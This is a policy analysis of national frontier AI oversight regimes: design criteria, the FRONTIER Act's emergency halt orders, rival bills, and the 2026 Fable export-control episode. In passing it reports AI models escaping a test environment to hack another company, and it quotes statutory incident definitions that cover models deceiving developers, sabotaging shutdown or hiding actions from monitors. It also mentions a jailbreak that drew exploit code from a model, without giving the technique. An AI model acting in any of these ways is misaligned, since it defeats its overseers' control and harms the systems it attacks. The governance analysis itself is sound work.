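# Tradeoffs among desirable properties of national frontier AI regimes

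## What a frontier AI regime is asked to do, and what counts as a tradeoff

A national frontier AI regime is the set of laws, agencies and informal arrangements through which a country oversees the companies that build its most capable AI models. It should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly without giving politicians a tool to use against their critics. It should let officials learn what happens inside the companies without leaking company secrets, and it should survive the next election. Some of these aims support each other, but others conflict, so a government can get more of one only by accepting less of another.

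### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Modern general-purpose AI is built on foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can then be used for many tasks, from writing code to analysing scientific papers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time.

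A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". American bills often set one by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, sets it at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. This number is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding ties 10^26 operations in particular to catastrophic potential. Californian legislators proposed the figure in 2024, intending it to cover the next generation of models.

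Few companies work at this scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its frontier systems. PBS lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies sometimes called "frontier labs". An agency supervising so few companies can get to know each of them well, but it can also become too friendly with them. Having so few also makes it easier for a minister with a grudge to target one of them.

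### Why governments oversee them

Frontier oversight targets what lawmakers call catastrophic risk. This is narrower than AI harm in general, since many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes that a country can prosecute without a special regime. The FRONTIER Act, whose definition is typical of American bills, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of three ways. The model might give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the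 control of its developer or user.

Ordinary courts mostly act after damage is done, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that some of the damage from powerful AI could be irreversible, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from this disagreement that the main job of a regime, for now, may be to let the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. On this view, a regime that could only punish would lack its most useful function.

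Events in 2026 made the risks more concrete. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the model prompted a White House that favored deregulation to consider government review of models before release. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own.

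### What a regime consists of

A complete regime has five working parts:

- rules, which set out the precautions that developers must take;
- information, such as published safety plans and reports of accidents;
- verification, by which someone other than the developer checks that the information is true and the precautions adequate;
- intervention, the power to restrict or stop a model;
- penalties for those who break the rules.

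The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act shows all five parts in a single bill, including emergency orders. Most existing regimes are less complete. CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules, including six American state bills, and found that they agree on the first two parts. All nine expect developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework, at least in redacted form. The states disagree about whether verification should include compulsory outside evaluation. Intervention has the least support. California's SB 1047 (2024) contained a shutdown requirement, which became one of its most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has one.

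A country's AI regime includes more than its AI statutes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under agreements that no AI statute requires. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS records both. A country can therefore intervene using powers that its legislators never designed for AI, and anyone judging its regime has to count those powers too.

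### The arrangements in force and on the table

The US federal government has so far relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models and states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Congress has considered going further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as broad, covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that news of Mythos's abilities had moved her to support the draft. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23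 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September.

Three states acted earlier, all focusing on what developers must disclose about their safety practices. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS judges that the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

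### Ten criteria

A criterion is a property by which to judge a regime. Ten of them cover most of what people ask of frontier oversight.

- *Power to halt*: how quickly and surely the government can stop the development, release or internal use of a dangerous model.
- *Resistance to abuse*: how hard it is for officials to turn a regulatory power to ends other than those it exists for, such as punishing a critic.
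- *Resistance to capture*: how well the regulator withstands steering by the industry it oversees. Abuse starts with officials, capture with companies.
- *Access to information*: how much overseers can learn about models, tests and decisions inside the developers.
- *Security of that information*: how well overseers keep what they learn from thieves, rival companies and foreign governments.
- *Public accountability*: whether citizens, journalists and legislators can see enough of the regime's work to judge it and to demand changes.
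- *Candor*: how ready the regime leaves developers to look for their own safety problems, write them down and report them.
- *Adaptability*: how quickly officials or legislators can change the rules when the technology or the evidence changes.
- *Durability*: how well the regime survives elections, lobbying and swings of public mood.
- *Balance of uniformity with redundancy*: whether developers face one consistent set of demands while more than one overseer still has a chance to catch a mistake.

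The ten criteria do not include avoiding harm to innovation, although that concern dominates the political argument. President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the June order because, as PBS reported, he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead in AI. Innovation is a serious criterion and could be added as an eleventh. But the ten would conflict with one another even if compliance cost companies nothing, and people who agree on how much safety is worth can still disagree about how to resolve those conflicts.

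### Efficient and dominated designs

Politicians often defend an unattractive feature of a law as necessary to achieve something else, and sometimes they are right. Three hypothetical regimes, each scored from 0 to 10 on two criteria, illustrate when.

| Imaginary regime | How it stops a model | Power to halt | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone Call | A minister rings the company; nobody reviews the decision | 9 | 3 |
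| Hearing | A minister must first justify the order in writing to a judge | 5 | 8 |
| Committee | Three agencies must all agree; no judge ever looks at the order | 5 | 4 |

Design *x* dominates design *y* if it scores at least as high on every criterion (*x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for all *i*) and strictly higher on at least one (*x*ⱼ > *y*ⱼ for some *j*). A design is efficient if no available alternative dominates it. Improving an efficient design on one criterion therefore requires giving up something on another.

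Hearing dominates Committee because it is just as fast and much harder to abuse. Phone Call does not dominate Committee, because it scores one point lower on resistance to abuse, but one dominating alternative is enough. The country could switch from Committee to Hearing and get more protection with the same delay, so a minister would be wrong to defend Committee by saying that safeguards take time.

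Phone Call and Hearing are both efficient. Moving from Phone Call to Hearing is a real tradeoff because it gains five points of resistance to abuse but loses four points of halting power, and none of the three designs offers that gain without the loss. Choosing between Phone Call and Hearing requires a judgement about how much each criterion matters. Rejecting Committee requires only a ranking of the designs on each criterion, without weighing the criteria or assigning exact scores. This is useful because nobody can reliably measure resistance to abuse to the nearest point.

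Whether a regime is efficient or dominated depends on which other regimes are available. Suppose someone invents a fourth regime, in which an order takes effect at once but lapses after a week unless a judge confirms it, and it scores 8 on both criteria. Hearing, which had been efficient, is now dominated. The tradeoff that seemed unavoidable was a limit of the known designs. Phone Call is still efficient, but only because it scores one point higher on speed than the new regime, so an efficient design is not necessarily a sensible one.

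The labels also depend on which criteria people count. If Committee proves very durable because three agencies will each defend it against repeal, it beats Hearing on durability, and Hearing no longer dominates it. With ten criteria, people can argue that almost any design is best at something. Anyone who calls a regime simply bad therefore has to check it against the whole list, and so does anyone who defends its faults as necessary for a hidden strength.

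### Where the conflicts come from

Four mechanisms produce most of the real conflicts among the criteria.

*The same power can be used well or badly.* An official who can stop a dangerous model within hours can also stop the product of a company that has embarrassed the government. Speed, breadth and freedom from court delays make the power useful both in an emergency and for abuse. A safeguard has to distinguish the two uses, which usually takes facts and time, and both are scarce in an emergency. Less drastic powers have the same problem. An agency that can relax a rule that has become pointless can also relax one that the industry merely dislikes, so discretion makes regulatory capture easier as well as abuse.

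*The same information can help both friends and adversaries.* A precise account of how a model broke into a bank's software helps a regulator judge the danger, but it also helps another attacker repeat the break-in. Each official who holds a copy is another person a spy might steal it from. The state laws' redacted safety frameworks are a compromise between disclosure and secrecy, and the June order goes further towards secrecy by classifying the process that measures models' cyber capabilities. But secrecy also keeps evidence from voters and outside scientists, so they cannot spot and correct official mistakes.

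*A penalty changes what people reveal.* A fine for an accident gives a company a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to investigate too closely or put suspicions in writing. The danger is greatest when only the developer can notice the problem. For instance, reportable incidents under the FRONTIER Act include a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls. Outsiders would rarely see this. If the engineers who might see it expect trouble for reporting it, there will be no record to disclose or keep secret.

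*A commitment limits later choice.* Companies plan around rules they expect to last, and citizens want protections that a new government cannot quickly drop. But a rule that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the history of the internet, warn that early design choices can set the course of policy for years. Promising one national rulebook is also a commitment. It spares developers a patchwork of state laws, but gives up the chance that state lawmakers will notice a problem federal lawmakers missed.

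The compute threshold shows how quickly a commitment can become outdated. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computation on each question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

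## How an emergency order to halt a model works

An emergency order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model at short notice. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of this power. The most detailed is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of its roughly sixteen pages cover what happens before and after a model is shut down, including what evidence officials need, who can challenge them, and when the order expires.

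### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The Secretary of Commerce may order a halt after finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that means a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The Act sets no minimum probability for the risk, and no harm needs to have occurred yet. A test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen might be enough.

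The Secretary might learn of the danger from a developer's incident report or from a licensed private assessor, which would have to refer imminent risks within 72 hours. Before acting, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the rest of the regime, but does not need that official's agreement. The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must also apply them to the model and attach the result.

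A full finding takes time to write, so the Act lets the Secretary act in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. Before issuing the order, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect as soon as officials serve it on the developer.

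A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. The order lapses 7 days after the decision, or at 45 days if that comes first. A developer that asks on day 1 will therefore have a decision by day 31, and the halt will end by day 38 unless a final order follows. If the developer asks on day 10, the halt may last the full 45 days. The Secretary cannot restart the 45 days by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

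A final order lasts 90 days. It requires the full written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only after the hearing process has ended and while the provisional order is in force. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts. The Act does not limit the number of renewals.

An order can cover training, release, use inside the company, or any combination of these. It might bar only certain customers or uses, or suspend a model until the developer adds a specified safeguard. Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. Without the rule on later models, a company could train a successor on the banned model's outputs and release it under a new name.

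At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of proof and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. But the hearing takes place inside the department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The developer can later sue in the federal district court in Washington, though suing does not pause the order. The court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge checks whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and does not decide anew whether the model is dangerous.

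Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. If the provisional order lapses and no final order follows, no judge ever reviews its factual basis. The Act requires publication of final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not of provisional orders. Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days and a report on the use of the power twice a year.

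A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasts 45 days could cost $450 million, which a company earning billions from a model might decide to pay. Anyone who willfully violates an order also risks up to ten years in prison, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.

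Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on this ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This limit covers only restrictions based on that risk, so if an official cited espionage or trade policy instead, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

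### Other designs

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a halt to a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. In Europe, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such requests with fines.

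| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In House committee in September 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | In force |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has already occurred | Commission judges the step necessary and appropriate |
| Reach | Training, release and internal use | Models offered to customers | Models on the EU market |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None stated | None stated |
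| Top civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American bills differ most in their triggers. Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident can be a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, even if no damage results. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million also counts, a far lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. But the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after an incident has happened, so a test showing that a model that follows instructions could help a terrorist is not enough.

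The incident must also happen outside structured testing. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), two models in the OpenAI hack that preceded the bill escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. A developer in OpenAI's position could argue that everything its models did was part of a test. That argument looks weak because the models attacked another company's systems, but a short amendment would rule it out.

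In other respects, the Kill Switch Act supplies what section 8 lacks. It would require companies to keep a working means of stopping a model, cutting off users and shutting the system down. Officials would also have to consider less drastic steps, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version. A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would be denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could go to a federal appeals court without waiting for a second order. However, the order has no expiry date, so a company that loses its appeals may have no way to end it. Congress could combine the Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement with the other bill's expiry dates and lose almost no speed, which suggests that neither bill is efficiently designed as written.

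Two further proposals have no public text to compare. One is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on 19 November 2026. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the wording.

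Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe and allow challenges to its decisions in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that no text was public and that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the final bill covers only release, the government could not use it to halt a model still in training, and perhaps not one already on sale.

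Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The developer could go ahead until the judge ruled, unless the court granted a temporary order, whereas under section 8 the model is off while the two sides dispute the evidence. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said that the draft lets companies dictate an acceptable body count. Neely answers that a threshold for using one power does not make smaller harms acceptable, but adds that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

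None of the American proposals is law, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in January 2027 will lapse. Most of the proposals assume that somebody will be able to recognize an imminent catastrophe, and none specifies how sure that person has to be. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes this assumption.

### How sure officials should be

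Officials deciding whether to halt a model can err by stopping a safe one or leaving a dangerous one running. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the loss from halting a safe model and *D* the loss from not halting a dangerous one. For simplicity, suppose that a halt prevents all of *D* and that halting a dangerous model causes negligible loss.

Halting is then a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving the model running is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pD*. Officials should halt when

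*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *D*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

Suppose that halting a safe model costs $2 billion in lost business and that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage if left running. Halting has the lower expected cost when the probability *p* that the model is dangerous is above 2/102, or about 2%. At *p* = 5%, the expected cost is $5 billion for leaving the model running and $1.9 billion for halting it.

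The threshold depends heavily on the feared damage and the cost of the order. If the feared damage is only $1 billion, the minimum for property damage in the FRONTIER Act, then halting at a cost of $2 billion makes sense only when *p* exceeds two thirds. A cheaper order lowers the threshold. Restricting one risky use for a few weeks might cost $200 million, which would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2% if $100 billion were at stake. This is a good reason to have short provisional orders and partial restrictions, which protect companies and also let officials act sooner on weaker evidence.

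The rule also affects what "adequate evidence" should mean. If the Secretary had to prove that a disaster was more likely than not, an order based on a 5% risk would always fail, even though it was the right decision. The Secretary should instead have to show good evidence that the probability is about 5%. Section 8 fits this reading, since the finding concerns a risk, but a hearing officer or judge used to ordinary disputes might still require proof that a disaster is more likely than not.

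Suppose officials follow the rule honestly, estimate accurately, and issue every order at *p* = 5%. Nineteen orders in twenty will then stop a model that was safe. An official who invents dangers to punish a company will stop a safe model nearly every time, so the two records will look almost the same to an outsider.

Even a series of orders would not soon show whether officials were acting honestly. The chance that an honest official stops ten safe models in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It falls below 5% only after 59 in a row, and a country with five to ten frontier developers may never issue that many orders. The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually finds out whether each halted model was dangerous, which a successful halt can make impossible. Because outcomes are of very little help, anyone trying to distinguish an honest order from a pretext has to examine the evidence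 officials had when they acted.

### What an order cannot reach

The calculation above assumed that a halt prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only a tenth, the benefit of halting falls from $100 billion to $10 billion and the threshold rises from about 2% to 17%. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence when an order is likely to prevent only part of the damage, which can happen in several ways.

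The most obvious limit on an emergency order is the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once a developer has published them, anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights, and officials would struggle to find that person anyway. For the same reason, an order cannot reach stolen weights or a copy that a model has made of itself on someone else's computers. In an interview recorded in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu urged Congress to act within the year and cited the danger of hacking by advanced closed-weight models. An order can stop these models because their developers keep the weights to themselves.

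Models run abroad are a second gap. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model, so a foreign company could legally be subject to an order. But if its staff, servers and money are all overseas, an American court has few ways to enforce one. The government might block American customers from using the model, but people in other countries could still use it for cyberattacks.

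A developer may use its strongest model internally for months, to write code or do research, before the public hears of it. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to stop this, but the Secretary has to know about it first. The Kill Switch Act would not reach such a model unless officials widened its definitions, because it covers only systems that a company makes available to others. The European power has a similar gap because it concerns models on the market. An emergency power is therefore of little use unless the government keeps getting information from inside developers, and the FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside assessment only of the largest ones.

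### The case against halting powers

Critics can object that officials who act at a 5% threshold will be wrong most of the time, and that a mistaken halt may do much more damage than they expect. If banks, hospitals and software companies rely on a model for their daily work, halting it might cost $10 billion instead of $2 billion, which raises the threshold to about 9%. A halt can also make people less safe. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find software flaws, and switching it off for everybody leaves those flaws unrepaired. Narrow orders answer much of this objection. Under section 8, the Secretary could cut off the general public but leave access open to security teams. However, a narrow order takes more knowledge to write, and officials in a hurry may prefer a broad one.

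Investors may also avoid companies whose main product the government can switch off. For the largest developers, the direct effect looks small. If there is a 5% chance each year of an order that costs a developer $2 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so that loss is at most about 3% of such a company's annual AI spending. A young company with one model and no other income is much more exposed. A provisional order followed by a single final order could keep it closed for up to 135 days, and the emergency power applies to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. Nobody has yet used a statute like this against an AI company, so how investors would react is a guess.

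The objection with the most political weight is that an order stops one company while its competitors at home and abroad carry on. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges the Trump administration's argument that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness. If several competitors are a few months from the same dangerous capability, halting the first company gains only those months. The delay may still be valuable, but only if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for an attack. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Because drivers work their own brakes, the comparison fits the bill's requirement that developers install an off-switch better than it fits government orders.

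Opponents of a statute also have to explain what would happen without one. The government has already restricted frontier models once, with the export controls it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. LawAI argues that even if the decision was justified, officials had to improvise and the company got no due process. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticizes the process as ad hoc and the evaluation as debatable. These criticisms support a statute only if the statute replaces the improvised powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to do this for imminent catastrophic risks. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

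## How governments can abuse halting powers, and what safeguards cost

The US government acted against frontier developers three times in 2026 without any statute written for the purpose. In March the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, in June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two strongest models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at officials' request. Officials cited security each time. Anthropic and many outside observers suspected that the motive was punishment, at least in the first two cases, and the lack of safeguards made that suspicion hard to confirm or dismiss.

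### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

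Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. This covered people abroad, foreign nationals living in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

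The letter was an "is informed" letter, a tool from export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

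Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, inside the United States, giving technology to a foreigner counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. Officials could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd, since it concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the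 world.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal authority at least plausible, because an answer from Fable that would help someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled technology. The case for a blanket ban would then depend on how badly Fable's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

Their disagreement began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Giving the government's side, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak made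 a cyber weapon usable. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but the tests are easy to repeat, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If the tests are right, the halt removed very little danger, because an attacker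 could have immediately switched to another model.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown.

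The model came back with an extra safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this continued older cooperation, and some may be good policy. But a government that can halt a model can also bargain over it, and Anthropic made these promises while its newest products depended on Lutnick's permission and no published rule defined what the government could ask for.

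### The Pentagon's blacklisting and the GPT-5.6 launch

The June order looked suspicious mainly because of an earlier dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and on 26 February the company refused to drop those restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

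Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Part of the evidence was that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin called inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

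The D.C. Circuit court of appeals upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that dislikes the ruling, explains the majority's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority thought it owed the Pentagon more deference on national security, and it read the statute as covering what a contractor does, regardless of why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the statute to cover covert sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing in November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

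OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 without a government order. It had planned an open launch on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused after watching what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, came close to confirming this in July. He told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if companies do not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

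### What is known about motive

Lin's findings are the best evidence that officials in this administration have punished Anthropic for its views, but they concern the Pentagon, and Lutnick works in a different department. The evidence on whether the June order was such a punishment is mixed.

Several facts suggest that the government acted on a grudge against Anthropic. It had reportedly approved Fable days before and had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Other evidence suggests a real scare. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, which had little to gain from hurting it. Lutnick lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The government also slowed down OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center's *Trump's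 Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that allies of the administration have denied any link to the feud.

Nobody outside the government knows what tests, if any, officials ran before 5:21 that Friday. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, then said that another part of the department does the evaluating. No other agency had reviewed the decision. Officials also gave different reasons for it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, while Sacks spoke of a jailbreak and a cyber weapon. These reasons are consistent if officials feared that Chinese spies would use the jailbreak, but a careful written finding would have included that explanation.

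The facts fit a hasty reaction to a real warning, made easier by existing hostility, at least as well as they fit a planned punishment. A regime should enable the public to tell which it was.

### What research on emergency powers shows

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) distinguishes two ways countries handle emergencies. The older one is constitutional and goes back to the Roman dictatorship. The Senate recognized the emergency and the consuls named a dictator, so the dictator never decided whether there was an emergency. He served for at most six months and could not rewrite the constitution. Modern democracies mostly pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers. This is more flexible, but such statutes tend to stay on the books and become a normal part of government. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is also statutory, and it lacks the Roman separation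 because the Secretary of Commerce both declares the emergency and issues the order.

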